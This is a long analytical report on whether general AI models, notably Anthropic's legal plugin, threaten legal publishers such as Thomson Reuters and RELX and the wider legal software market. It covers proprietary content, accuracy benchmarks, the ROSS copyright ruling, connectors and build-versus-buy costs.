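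OpenAI's sales are ahead of both of Peterson's growth paths. Starting from $24 billion in March 2026, even the steeper path reaches about $36 billion after a year, well below OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Its costs are the larger problem. Peterson's calculation starts with a cash loss equal to 10% of revenue, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, more than the $12.5 billion in quarterly revenue implied by the annualized figure. Operating losses and cash losses are different measures, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

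Anthropic's listing gave investors a direct way to value a company that mainly develops AI. Anthropic sold shares at $83 on 19 November and raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, nearly four times its February valuation, though part of the increase was new cash from investors. The shares reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.30 the next.

Troise and Veiga reported that Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion at its peak. That was more than double the May valuation Peterson used, so the revenue it would need in year ten rises roughly in proportion.

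## Do their own content and data protect legal publishers?

Legal publishers' own content gives their research products some protection, but it gives little protection in contract review, which is the work the legal plugin does. It also gives less protection to the new AI products that investors had expected to bring growth.

"Proprietary content" is a loose term that covers both material anyone may copy and material that exists only in one company's files. A general AI model can therefore replace some kinds much more easily than others.

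### What the publishers own

#### Court decisions and statutes

The text of American law is mostly free to copy. Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in federal judges' opinions, and the nonprofit Free Law Project publishes court decisions on a free website, CourtListener.

General models also learned a good deal of case law in training. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave ten models only the citation of an American case and asked them to pick its holding (the point of law it decided) from five options. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

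The free collections have gaps, however. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that AI systems sometimes failed to verify a citation because they lacked easy access to public court data or to the page numbers that lawyers cite.

Thomson Reuters also holds material that is not online. Its executives told Reuters (2026) that it has hundreds of years of British legal papers and more than a century of American archives, much of it undigitized. AI models cannot have been trained on documents that exist only on paper, but a lawyer checking a software contract will rarely need such documents.

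#### Summaries and classification

Westlaw calls its editors' summaries headnotes and their subject index the Key Number System. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the editors' guidelines in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. A headnote should be no longer than 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but it must make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

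A language model can write a similar summary of a public court opinion in seconds. Doing so consistently for every decision from many decades, and checking the results, is much harder. Thomson Reuters employs thousands of lawyers as editors, and a competitor would need either a comparable staff or a model accurate enough to make one unnecessary.

AI is making this work cheaper for the publishers too. Thomson Reuters (2026) told investors on its 5 February results call that its AI tools now classify documents and convert citations, and that American material reaches Westlaw 25% faster as a result. Similar technology should also make a competing index cheaper to build.

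#### Citators

A citator shows whether a case is still good law. Westlaw's is KeyCite, and LexisNexis has Shepard's.

Suppose a court upheld a type of non-compete clause in 2010, and a higher court rejected its reasoning in 2024. The text of the 2010 opinion stays the same, so a model that reads only that opinion will find what looks like a sound precedent. To notice the problem, the model has to find the later decision and recognize that both cases concern the same point. The later court may not use the word "overruled", and it may have rejected only one of several points in the earlier case.

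A citator therefore needs every later decision soon after the court issues it, and a reliable judgment of how each one affects earlier cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a real citation does not make an AI-generated legal claim reliable, because the authority must also support that claim in the right jurisdiction and on the right date.

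Citators are probably the hardest part of the legal material to replace. A competitor could build one from public decisions, but a single missing decision can make an answer wrong, and users can't easily tell that it is missing.

#### Practice notes and templates

Thomson Reuters' Practical Law supplies standard documents as well as guidance. General models can already write competent first drafts of many contracts, so this material is easier to replace than a citator.

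Customers also pay to have an experienced lawyer check templates and update them when the law changes. This matters most to lawyers working in an unfamiliar field. An in-house legal team with its own templates and a good playbook needs it less.

#### Records from customers and regulated sources

Some of RELX's best-protected data has little to do with legal publishing. In RELX's *Full Year Results Webcast* (2026), chief executive Erik Engstrom credited "contributory databases" with some of the growth in the company's insurance business, which brings in about 40% of the Risk division's revenue. Insurers supply their own records to these databases and can then check records from other insurers.

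For example, an insurer may want to know whether a driver has made three claims against other companies. That information is not on the internet, so a general model can't have learned it there. Every insurer that joins the database makes it more useful to the rest, so it is difficult for a newcomer to start a competing one.

More than 90% of the Risk division's revenue comes from exchanges between computers, which a better chatbot would not replace. For example, an insurer's system requests a record and uses it to price a policy, often without anyone reading the record.

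### The publishers' case

On the 5 February call, an analyst from Wells Fargo asked Thomson Reuters why a competitor with an AI tool could not easily copy Westlaw and Practical Law. Steve Hasker, the chief executive, said that lawyers had built up the content over decades, and in some countries centuries. He said the company also had the editors who create it, and had retrained them to help train its AI agents.

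Hasker said no significant new competitor had entered legal research. He had seen more competition in AI tools for legal workflows, but called that field "white space", meaning a market still new to the company. He also argued that lawyers need a higher standard than a general model can meet, because they are accountable for being correct. He gave no error rates to support this, and relied mainly on early sales of Westlaw Advantage, a research agent launched in August 2025, and customers' comments on it.

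Thomson Reuters also has some protection against job losses among its customers. Hasker said the company did not set prices by headcount, so a law firm that cuts its number of lawyers does not automatically pay less.

Engstrom said RELX's strategy is to start with content and add whatever technology makes it more useful. The company tests new models from all the main developers, including Anthropic, and builds the helpful ones into its products. He said large law firms typically use more than 100 software companies for workflow and administration, and that RELX had "virtually no revenue" from such software. By his account, RELX would lose very little if Anthropic took over that entire market.

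LexisNexis makes workflow tools that draw on its content. It had nearly 300 in February and could add two or three a day. If workflows are this easy to make, RELX may well be right that the content behind them is scarcer. But competitors can then make workflows just as quickly, so RELX has an advantage only in tasks that need its content. Nick Luff, the finance director, made the same distinction when he said that other tools could be useful, but that RELX's stood out where the work relied on "trusted, curated content".

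### Switching costs

Investment analysts make a related argument from switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. Morningstar's *Software Stocks* gives three reasons why customers of software and data companies tend to stay. They often have few other sources of the data or service, their staff need significant training to use a new system, and moving to another supplier or building a replacement can be very expensive or impossible.

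Suppose a law firm with 100 lawyers pays $500,000 a year for a research database, and a competitor offers an equally good one for $400,000. If each lawyer loses ten hours learning the new system, and an hour is worth $200 to the firm, switching costs $200,000, or two years of savings. The firm may also worry about missing an important case in the meantime, so it could reasonably stay with the more expensive supplier.

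If the competitor charged only $100,000, the firm would recover the cost in six months. Switching costs let a publisher charge more than its competitors, but only by a limited amount. AI may also reduce switching costs, because a lawyer who can ask questions in ordinary language needs less training than one who has to learn a database's search commands.

These protections help least with products the customer has not yet bought. A law firm can keep Westlaw for research and use Claude for contracts without switching anything. Morningstar identified slower growth in AI assistants as the main risk from the plugin, though it expected the publishers' position in legal research to last.

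High customer retention doesn't prove that content and data protect legal publishers. Morningstar found that customers were staying with their suppliers but had slowed their buying. They may have been trying out general AI models, or just waiting to see how AI developed.

### The case against the publishers

#### Contract work needs little of this content

To review a contract, Claude mainly needs the document and the customer's playbook, and the customer already has both. Publishers' headnotes and citators don't help it notice that a liability cap is too low.

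Some contract questions do require legal research. A company may need to know whether a non-compete clause is enforceable in California, or whether a new privacy law has made its standard wording unlawful. But a team that only occasionally has such questions may not want to pay for a full research subscription.

#### Public law can be enough

With the Free Law Project connector, Claude can search and quote real court opinions instead of relying on what it learned in training. This gives legal teams a free substitute for much of the publishers' case law, but not for their headnotes or citators.

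This may be enough for a lawyer who wants to understand a subject before taking further advice. A lawyer filing a brief in court has to know that every case it cites is still good law, so is more likely to keep paying for a commercial database.

#### Growth was supposed to come from new products

Thomson Reuters' executives told Reuters that Anthropic's product challenged the company in a fairly new market, and so threatened a relatively small part of the business. That is fair as a description of current revenue, but the company expected much of its growth to come from AI.

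Hasker called AI workflows "a significant white space opportunity" that would mostly add to the research business. Michael Eastwood, the finance director, expected revenue growth to strengthen after the first quarter, mainly because of AI-enabled products. Products with generative AI features made up 28% of the company's annual contract value at the end of 2025, up from 24% three months earlier. That figure includes research products such as Westlaw Advantage, so it overstates how much came from workflow tools.

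Competition had therefore increased in a market where Thomson Reuters hoped to expand, and its archives gave it the least help there.

RELX looks safer, but its statement that it has almost no workflow revenue depends on excluding the workflow tools that LexisNexis builds on its own content. RELX also attributed the growth of its legal division to customers moving to more valuable analytics and tools, including its AI assistant, Protégé. If a general model did some of these tools' tasks well enough, RELX could lose part of that growth without losing anything it calls workflow revenue.

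### How accurate is AI legal research?

If owning content makes a large difference, research products with their own databases should answer legal questions better than general models. Early studies found a wide gap. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that general chatbots gave false information in response to 58–82% of legal queries. A later study that Demir cites put the rate for commercial legal research tools at 17–33%. Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced.

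#### ChatGPT against specialist products

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study from October 2025, found a much smaller gap. American law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers. ChatGPT with web search, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers working without generative AI all answered the questions. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

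ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and so did the specialist products on average. The specialists scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. Citations counted for 40% of the total mark, so this advantage added only about 2.4 points to their overall score. Overall, the AI products scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%.

The specialists' databases consisted mainly of public material, according to Vals AI. Their advantage in citations is therefore evidence that an organized collection of law helps, but not that Westlaw's headnotes do. ChatGPT cited better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the web.

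The study has no scores for the companies at the center of the February sell-off. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025 and asked no follow-up questions, and at least one of the participants was its customer.

#### Westlaw and LexisNexis against a university tool

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested both leading publishers on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state lets people start a business while they receive benefits. Government lawyers had compiled the reference answers, a job that takes a team more than six months.

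Afane and colleagues tested Stanford's own research tool, STARA, and the publishers' tools for comparing the law in all fifty states. They compared these tools with the best system from an earlier study. That system searched the statutes and gave the relevant passages to a general model.

| System | Answers correct | "Yes" answers that were correct | Actual provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
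| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| General model with search | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the real provisions but answered yes too often, reporting 596 that were not in the reference answers. The LexisNexis tool missed most of the provisions. When the researchers repeated 24 questions, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed half of its answers and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

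Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's score to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not correct the publishers' scores in the same way, but they checked a sample of three questions and found that only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were correct. Full corrections would therefore probably not have raised the publishers' scores to STARA's level.

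For research across state statutes, which are public, a good method mattered more than a publisher's database. STARA did better than both publishers because of how it searched and read the statutes. It keeps track of a law's structure, definitions and cross-references, and takes at least 50 minutes to answer one question for all fifty states.

The results cover one field of law, and members of the team that tested STARA had also helped develop it. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. They did not test Westlaw Advantage, the product Hasker had praised. Answering questions about statutes also involves little use of headnotes or citators.

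#### Invented citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft documents from the same 92 prompts. They then checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

The rate fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures do not give the current rate.

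Even a low rate of invented citations matters in a document that cites many cases. If a brief cites 15 cases and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is invented is about 17% at GPT-4o's best rate and 64% at GPT-5.1's. The newer models also cited more cases per document and cited less famous ones, which take longer to check.

AI can do some of that checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into extracts from real briefs and added some false case summaries written by AI. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

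#### Citing the wrong case

Connecting a model to a database largely prevents it from citing a case that doesn't exist, but the model may still cite a real case for something the court never decided. Demir reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 933 of which included this kind of mistake.

Demir measured the problem with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose the holding the court had given for it. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

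When the correct holding was not available, six general models still chose a wrong one in 38–86% of passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, 37.8%, even though it scored 88.2% when the correct holding was always available. A model can therefore score well on ordinary research questions and still tend to give an answer when the right authority is missing.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the passages that had no correct one, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26.2% of the passages where there was one. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved Gemini's wrong citations.

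This is the closest of these tests to a citator's work, but Demir did not test whether models could recognize an overruled case. The general models were mostly inexpensive and ran with little reasoning, so stronger models might do better. The decision models cost very little to run, and one matched Gemini on the standard task at about 1/55 of the cost. If competitors can check citations reliably and cheaply, the publishers will lose part of their advantage.

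People who use a publisher's product still need to check its output. Demir cites a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Copyright can also protect the publishers by stopping competitors from copying what their editors write. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, decided that Westlaw's headnotes qualify for copyright and that an AI company had infringed that copyright. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the decision the first American appeals ruling on whether training AI can be fair use.

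#### What ROSS did

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence to build a search engine that could answer legal questions in plain language. It had about ten million public court opinions to search, but the program needed examples to learn which passages answered a question well.

ROSS hired another company, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase and its subcontractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The passage marked "great" was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so ROSS gained from the Westlaw editors' choice of passage as well as their words.

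Thomson Reuters sued ROSS, and in February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reported that Bibas made the comparison without an expert because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes himself.

#### What the ruling protects

ROSS argued that its copying was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

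Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose while trying to become a direct competitor. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

The ruling protects the editors' wording, but not the law they summarize. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that Thomson Reuters itself argued ROSS could have built its product from the opinions it already had. A competitor can still have a model read public opinions and write its own summaries, provided it doesn't copy Westlaw's. The ruling would not have helped against the legal plugin, which contains no headnotes.

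Critics think the court protected too much. Dave Hansen of the nonprofit Authors Alliance argued in its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright doesn't cover the wording, because protecting it would in effect give someone ownership of the idea. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes that closely follow a court's language. But Bibas had limited the ruling to headnotes whose wording clearly differed from the opinion and closely matched ROSS's questions.

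#### Why it leaves generative AI undecided

ROSS's program only returned passages from existing opinions, while a general model such as Claude produces its own text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case.

Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, named two other differences between the ROSS case and the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. ROSS competed more directly with the company whose work it had copied, and headnotes are less creative than many of the works in the other cases. The first difference helps developers, who can argue that a general model serves a new purpose and doesn't replace the books it learned from, but the second helps novelists, who can argue that a novel deserves stronger protection than a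 headnote.

In those cases, judges have to decide whether training a model to write new text is a different enough purpose, and which kinds of market harm count. The Third Circuit's ruling on ROSS doesn't settle either question. The court's decisions bind federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, although judges elsewhere may find its reasoning persuasive.

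The ROSS case may also continue, because the Third Circuit answered only two questions that the trial judge had referred to it before the case was over. For now, the ruling puts Thomson Reuters in a better position to demand payment from companies that want to train competing search tools on its headnotes.

### Which company's material is hardest to replace?

The tests above cover only law, so a comparison with LSEG, Experian and Pearson has to rely on where each company gets its material. On that basis, Experian's material is the best protected, followed by LSEG's data, Pearson's tests and legal research.

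Experian's credit files record events that a model can't work out from public text. If a borrower missed a payment last month, only the borrower and the lender know until the lender reports it. The law also restricts who may see such records. Experian competes with other credit agencies that hold similar files, but a newcomer with a better language model would still lack the lenders' records.

LSEG's protection varies more from product to product. Without a source, a model cannot produce live market prices or the Reuters news that LSEG supplies exclusively. But company accounts are usually public, and a general model can read and compare them. Bankers may also need less of LSEG's software for studying its data, even if they still have to buy the data.

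A model can write hundreds of test questions in minutes, but it cannot supply Pearson's records of how thousands of earlier candidates answered. Those records help examiners keep a test equally difficult from year to year. Universities and employers also have to accept a test's results. That recognition may protect Pearson's tests more than their content does, but it protects ordinary courses much less.

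Legal research has the weakest protection because its raw material is public, models have already learned much of it, and copyright covers only what the editors add. Citators and careful checking still matter a lot to lawyers who go to court. But publishers have to keep doing that work better than a competitor with the same public decisions, and they did not do so in the Stanford test of state statutes.

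The size of the share price falls on 3 February followed almost the same order. The exception was LSEG, whose shares fell further than Pearson's, although its live prices and exclusive news look harder for a general AI model to replace than Pearson's exam questions.

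## Is Anthropic a rival or a supplier to legal software companies?

Anthropic is both a rival and a supplier. Legal software companies pay to use Claude inside their products, and since January 2026 Anthropic has offered its own legal tools to those companies' customers. Rudy DeFelice of the consultancy Harbor described the release of Claude for Legal in May as Claude's move "from backroom to front room". Bloomberg Government reported that Claude was already the favorite model of legal technology companies before that release.

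Harvey and Legora, the start-ups that sell AI to lawyers, built their businesses on language models they do not own, as LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) notes. The publishers use other companies' models too. In 2025 LexisNexis gave users of its research service access to Claude Sonnet 4 and three OpenAI models.

Other AI developers now have the same double role. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reported that Google released a legal product in August, OpenAI in September and Microsoft in October. Like Anthropic, each combines its own legal tools with connectors to specialist products. Harvey and Legora are partners in Microsoft's product, so a lawyer can reach them from inside a product that competes with them.

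### Which products are most exposed?

A "wrapper" is a product that adds little to the general AI model behind it. Suppose a start-up charges lawyers to upload NDAs to its website. The site sends each NDA to Claude with a page of hidden instructions, then displays the answer. A customer that already pays for Claude could write similar instructions itself or copy Anthropic's. The legal plugin is also a wrapper by this definition, but Anthropic gives it away.

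Some customers had reached this conclusion before the plugin came out. Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property website Zillow, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) that legal teams joke about paying "a lot of money for glorified prompts". In the same article, the legal technology strategist Richard Tromans expected the plugin to hurt basic contract review companies, but noted that most of them are not publicly traded. So on 3 February investors mostly could not sell shares in the companies most exposed to the plugin.

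Products are safer if they hold something a model cannot generate. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* lists proprietary data, regulatory compliance, network effects and transactions that run through the product. DocuSign has some of this protection because its customers need a record of who signed what, and the other party to the contract has to accept that record.

Software that manages all of a company's contracts also does more than a wrapper. Jenn McCarron, a former head of legal operations at Netflix, said in February that Cowork made individual employees more productive but was "not a platform" for a whole department. She had an interest in that distinction because she co-founded Contracts.ai. Anthropic has since narrowed the gap. Its *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026), from 28 October, describes shared tools that list a team's open matters, compare many contracts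 in one table and send unusual clauses to whoever approves exceptions.

Harvey's growth suggests that a company can build on other companies' models and still sell something customers value. Investors valued it at $8 billion in February and $15.5 billion in September. By September it had more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). That is roughly $130,000 per customer. But revenue doesn't show how much Harvey keeps after paying for the models.

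### The rebound of 24 February

Three weeks after the legal plugin unsettled investors, Anthropic held a presentation about working with software companies. It announced plugins for investment banking, wealth management and human resources that it was developing with partners. *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026) lists LSEG, FactSet, DocuSign and Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, among the partners. LegalZoom, Intuit and Intapp, which makes software for professional firms, announced separate agreements with Anthropic the same day.

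Thomson Reuters shares rose about 11% that day. Reuters (2026) reported gains of about 6% for FactSet, 4% for Salesforce, and 2.6% each for DocuSign and LegalZoom. The S&P 500 software and services index gained 1.3%.

Investors had some reason to be relieved. A customer who uses Claude to fetch data from FactSet still needs FactSet. AI developers also buy business software. *AI Crushed Software Stocks. Now It's Saving Them* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are both customers of Salesforce and Workday.

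But part of the rise was probably a recovery from the day before. On Monday the software index had fallen to its lowest level in ten months, after Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI layoffs push unemployment to 10.2% in 2028. IBM, which Reuters did not list among the partners, fell steeply on Monday and gained 2.7% on Tuesday, slightly more than DocuSign.

The rebound was also small compared with the earlier losses. The index was still down 23% for the year and needed to rise about 30% to recover that loss. Thomson Reuters needed to rise almost 19% just to reverse its fall on 3 February.

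### Who connects to whom, and who pays?

A legal software company can work with Anthropic by offering its service inside Claude through a connector or by putting Claude inside its own product. The choice matters because the company whose product a lawyer opens first has a better chance of selling that lawyer something else.

#### Thomson Reuters

On 12 May Thomson Reuters (2026) announced a connector that lets lawyers use CoCounsel from Claude. It also said it had rebuilt the next version of CoCounsel on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents. In August it released an expanded version of the connector.

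To use the CoCounsel Legal connector, a customer needs a Claude account and a CoCounsel subscription, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector*. Thomson Reuters presumably also pays Anthropic when CoCounsel runs on Claude, though its announcement gives no amounts. If the customer has a paid Claude plan, Anthropic can earn money from the same lawyer both directly and through Thomson Reuters. CourtListener, a free alternative, became available in Claude on the same day, according to LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026).

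Thomson Reuters designed the connector to keep the legal work in its own system. Claude cannot search Westlaw directly. It passes the whole request to CoCounsel through a single tool called Ask CoCounsel, waits several minutes for a research answer, and shows the result. If a lawyer attaches a contract to the Claude conversation, CoCounsel does not receive it unless the lawyer also asks Claude to upload it there.

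The connector's terms also forbid customers from using Thomson Reuters' content with another "Professional AI Tool". A legal team that wants to give Practical Law's standard clauses to one of Claude's own legal plugins should check whether the ban covers this use. The connector is still a pilot, and Thomson Reuters can withdraw it without notice.

#### LexisNexis

LexisNexis has concentrated on putting Anthropic's tools inside its own product. On 24 February it announced that it had added the legal plugin to Protégé, its AI assistant. Legal IT Insider's *From market meltdown to strategic realignment* (2026) describes this as a way for LexisNexis to defend its position, because customers get the plugin's abilities while staying in LexisNexis's system and using its data. In March, LexisNexis's technology chief and Anthropic's general counsel promoted the integration together in *The Power of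 Agentic AI for Legal Work* (Dickason and Bleich, 2026).

LexisNexis added the larger set of Claude legal plugins in May. It now markets them to in-house teams, along with more than 100 ready-made workflows, in *Lexis+ with Protégé is Now Purpose-Built AI*. It did not have to pay for the text of the original plugin.

LexisNexis was more cautious about letting its content into general models. Dickason (2026), in *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI*, compared general models alone, general models with a LexisNexis connector, and Protégé. A connector failed the test if the model added its own citations or legal interpretations to what LexisNexis supplied, because a lawyer might think LexisNexis had verified all of it. The model also had to answer consistently when asked the same question several times.

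Dickason wrote that the policy was "not a competitive posture". The danger is real, since models do cite real cases for rulings the courts never made. But Dickason published no error rates, and the policy also benefits LexisNexis commercially, because lawyers have to use its product to get its content.

#### Harvey, LSEG and others

Harvey wants to be available wherever its customers work. Since February, Claude users have been able to use Harvey within a conversation. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, told Legal IT Insider that most large companies would adopt Anthropic's products, which made Claude "another access point to Harvey". OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, so Harvey has ties to two competing model developers.

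LSEG's and FactSet's agreements cover financial data, not law. According to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, the February plugins connect directly to services such as FactSet instead of bypassing them. If LSEG and FactSet charge for that access as Thomson Reuters does, Claude gives them a new way to reach paying customers. Neither Cherian and colleagues nor the later Reuters report gives financial terms.

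Between May and late October, Anthropic added more than 60 legal connectors, including ones for Legora, Bloomberg Law and the contract review company Ivo. In announcing them, Anthropic also introduced a tool that compares contracts with a company's standard terms, which is much of what Ivo sells.

### Is a specialist tool still worth paying for?

Many in-house legal teams already have access to a general model because their employer pays for one. Allen pointed out that these subscriptions usually don't come out of the legal department's budget. Claude therefore looks free to the department, while the head of legal has to justify the price of a specialist tool. Since October, companies that pay for Microsoft's Copilot have also had contract review in Word.

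Sheena Ferrari, who ran legal operations at Fitbit, Zendesk and Snap, was less sure that the plugin would save money. She told Bloomberg Government that she would have to hire someone to set it up fully, a hidden cost. Legal software companies had also spent millions of dollars connecting their products to other programs, and in February they had more and better connections than Anthropic did.

Anthropic has since added many connectors, which weakens that objection, but someone still has to look after the tool. Chris Audet of the research firm Gartner said in May that many clients were asking whether to invest next in a general model or a specialist product. Gartner's view was that companies need both. Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades, who had welcomed the May release, compared Claude to a Swiss army knife, which is "great until you need to slice a steak".

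Several of the people quoted in this debate sell or advise on legal technology. Bloomberg Law, a sister company of Bloomberg Government, also sells legal research tools and is now one of Anthropic's partners.

### Build or buy: the costs

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out a way to compare buying software with building it using AI. The three University of Utah researchers compare the costs for one customer, one task and one period of time:

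cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + lock-in

cost of building = implementation + checking + migration + running costs + maintenance + expected cost of failure

Integration means connecting the product to other systems, migration means moving existing work into the new tool, and lock-in is the cost of depending on one supplier. Building makes sense if it costs less than buying after adjusting for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. The customer only has to copy the functions it uses.

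Malo and colleagues did not estimate these costs for legal software. The example below uses invented but plausible figures for a team of ten lawyers over three years. The team can buy a contract review product for $250 per lawyer per month, or adapt the legal plugin. The company already pays for Claude, and a lawyer's time costs it $150 an hour.

| Buying | Cost | Building | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
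| Subscription | $90,000 | Writing the playbook and instructions, 120 hours | $18,000 |
| Integration | $10,000 | Checking the tool on old contracts, 80 hours | $12,000 |
| Administration, 2 hours a month | $10,800 | Moving templates and records, 20 hours | $3,000 |
| Lock-in | $5,000 | Extra use of Claude, $100 a month | $3,600 |
| | | Maintenance, 8 hours a month | $43,200 |
| | | One extra missed problem a year, at $10,000 each | $30,000 |
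| **Total** | **$115,800** | **Total** | **$109,800** |

The formula counts failures only for the tool the customer builds, although bought products make mistakes too. The example therefore includes only problems the team's own tool would miss and the bought product would catch.

Building is $6,000 cheaper, but small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If each missed problem cost $20,000, buying would be cheaper by $24,000. Buying would also be cheaper if the legal department had to pay for Claude, even at $30 per lawyer per month. If the team hired someone half-time at $60,000 a year, as Ferrari's comment suggests it might, that salary alone would cost more than buying.

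Better AI lowers some of these costs more than others. Malo and colleagues report that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks in one programming test fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025. But in this example, implementation is about a sixth of the cost of building. Checking, maintenance and failures make up more than three quarters, and cheaper programming reduces those costs much less.

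Larger teams have more reason to build. With fifty lawyers, the subscription rises to $450,000 and the total cost of buying to $475,800. If the costs of extra Claude use and missed problems also rise fivefold and the other costs stay the same, building costs $244,200. A customer of that size would probably negotiate a discount.

The seller can lose money even if nobody builds anything. In the ten-lawyer example, the seller would have to cut its price by about $17 per lawyer per month to match the cost of building. Malo and colleagues expect that this price pressure could come before any loss of customers.

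### Are companies actually building instead of buying?

In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of those who answered reported that their employer had passed up one or more software purchases, either a whole product or an extra feature, because employees could use AI coding agents to make what was needed. McKinsey collected the 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026.

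This is the most direct evidence that the option to build software affects whether companies buy it, but it doesn't show how much money software companies lost. A company that decided against one $500 add-on counts the same as one that abandoned a $5 million contract. The survey also doesn't show whether companies finished their own tools or whether those tools worked. Deciding not to buy a new product is different from cancelling an existing one, and the 32% covers all kinds of software, not just legal products.

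Other figures suggest that few companies are replacing their suppliers. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 13,338 people who build software for their own organizations described its purpose. Most wrote small scripts or tools for their team, and only 18.6% were replacing a paid supplier. The 32% and 18.6% figures come from surveys of different people with different questions, so the gap between them does not show a trend.

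American investment figures show no general move from buying software to building it. Software that companies built for themselves fell from 14.0% of all private software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But these figures end before the legal plugin came out. They also measure in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so they would include almost nothing for a plugin that a lawyer adapted in an afternoon.

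The savings can be hard to judge. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, saved tens of thousands of dollars in fees by replacing the system it had paid for to manage its website. Sanity, the former supplier, replied that its product also helped people work together, which Cursor's replacement could not easily do. Programmers are also much better placed than lawyers to maintain their own software.

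### Could Anthropic favor its own products?

A company that supplies its competitors can make their products worse without raising its prices. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, describes three ways an AI developer could do it:

- It could give competitors slower responses, lower limits on use or fewer features.
- Its assistant could send users' requests to its own tools even when a competitor's would suit them better.
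- It could keep its best model for itself and chosen partners.

Besanson's mathematical model weighs the customers that the developer would win against the fees it would lose. Worse service pays if:

α × m × s × (1 − s + r) > p × ρ × η / q

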